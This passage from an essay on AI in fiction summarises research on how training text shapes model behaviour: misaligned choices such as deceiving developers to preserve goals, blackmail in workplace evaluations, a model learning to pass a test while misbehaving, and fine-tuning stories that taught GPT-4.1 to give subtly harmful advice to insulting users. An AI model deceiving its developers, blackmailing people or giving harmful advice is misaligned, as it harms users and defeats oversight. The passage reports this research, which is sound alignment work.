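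Other writers show the greater mind from outside, or give it a human voice. Leckie's Presger speak through Translators, while the Minds in *Excession* gossip and sulk. A writer can make a Machine's plan succeed without knowing how anyone could have devised it, because the writer decides what happens. But the writer still has to supply the guardian's motives, and has only human ones to draw on. A guardian's reasons for sparing people are therefore the least reliable part of these stories, although the characters' safety often depends on those reasons.

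### Stories as training data

Stories about AI might also affect AI more directly. Language models learn from text that includes fiction about rogue machines and essays warning about them. If a model learns from this text how an AI is expected to behave, it might behave that way.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which is small by current standards. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile machines such as HAL 9000. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. These documents made up about 1 percent of the total. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios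 with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals.

| Training text | Misaligned choices | On questions with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 percent | 22 percent |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51 percent | 40 percent |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9 percent | 6 percent |

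The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and worked better than removing the subject. The benefit lasted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model that saw extra bad examples throughout its training also did better than the ordinary model, at 21 percent. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They caution that choosing between two written options is a simple test, and that they could not afford to repeat the training runs.

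The invented documents behind these results included research papers and news articles as well as science fiction passages and film plots, so the results aren't about fiction alone. In a separate test using stories, Tice and colleagues added kindly AIs to 5,219 works of public-domain fiction, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a loyal AI companion. These were as long as novels, at about 169,000 tokens each (tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words). A second set of 28,872 shorter stories featured a virtuous being identified only by a special marker. Neither set worked nearly as well as the targeted documents, though the second helped somewhat when the researchers told the model that it was the being in the stories.

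The researchers offer several explanations. Long stories spend most of their words on scenery, plot and other characters. A small model may also not be able to apply a lesson from a story set on a Mississippi raft to a decision about whether to deceive its developers. The targeted documents also had an advantage because they closely resembled the test questions.

Anthropic's *teaching claude why*, a post about training its Claude models, is more encouraging about fiction. The company had been testing whether models would resort to blackmail in invented workplace scenarios. Training on very similar scenarios reduced the blackmail but didn't improve behaviour in a broader assessment. In its more technical account, Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Training on both stories about AIs behaving admirably and documents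 about the constitution that sets out Claude's intended values did improve behaviour, in tests quite unlike the stories. Anthropic used the two together, so this result doesn't show how much the fiction contributed.

The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since October 2025 had scored zero, the best possible result, on the blackmail evaluation. It credited stories in which AI characters face the same kind of pressure and explain why they refuse. The scores are limited evidence of good behavior in general, since Anthropic found that a model can learn to pass this test and still misbehave elsewhere.

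Stories about humans can change how an AI assistant behaves as well. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers further trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of them, the adviser is insulted and responds with subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of the conversations with insults.

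The researchers then had helpful characters start talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters start talking about crows. The assistant picked up the bee habit more often, because it resembled the helpful characters more. If the same effect holds for fictional machines, a polite humanoid that confiscates knives for people's own good might influence an assistant more than a killer robot would.

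How training on Banks's novels would affect an AI assistant's treatment of people remains a guess. *Story Imprinting* used stories of only 500 to 1,000 words with no clear plot, and says they aren't meant to resemble typical fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) studies real novels by comparing a version of the language model BERT trained on Wikipedia with one also trained on fiction. But it measures how much better the second version predicts missing words in novels it hasn't seen, not how an assistant would treat people.
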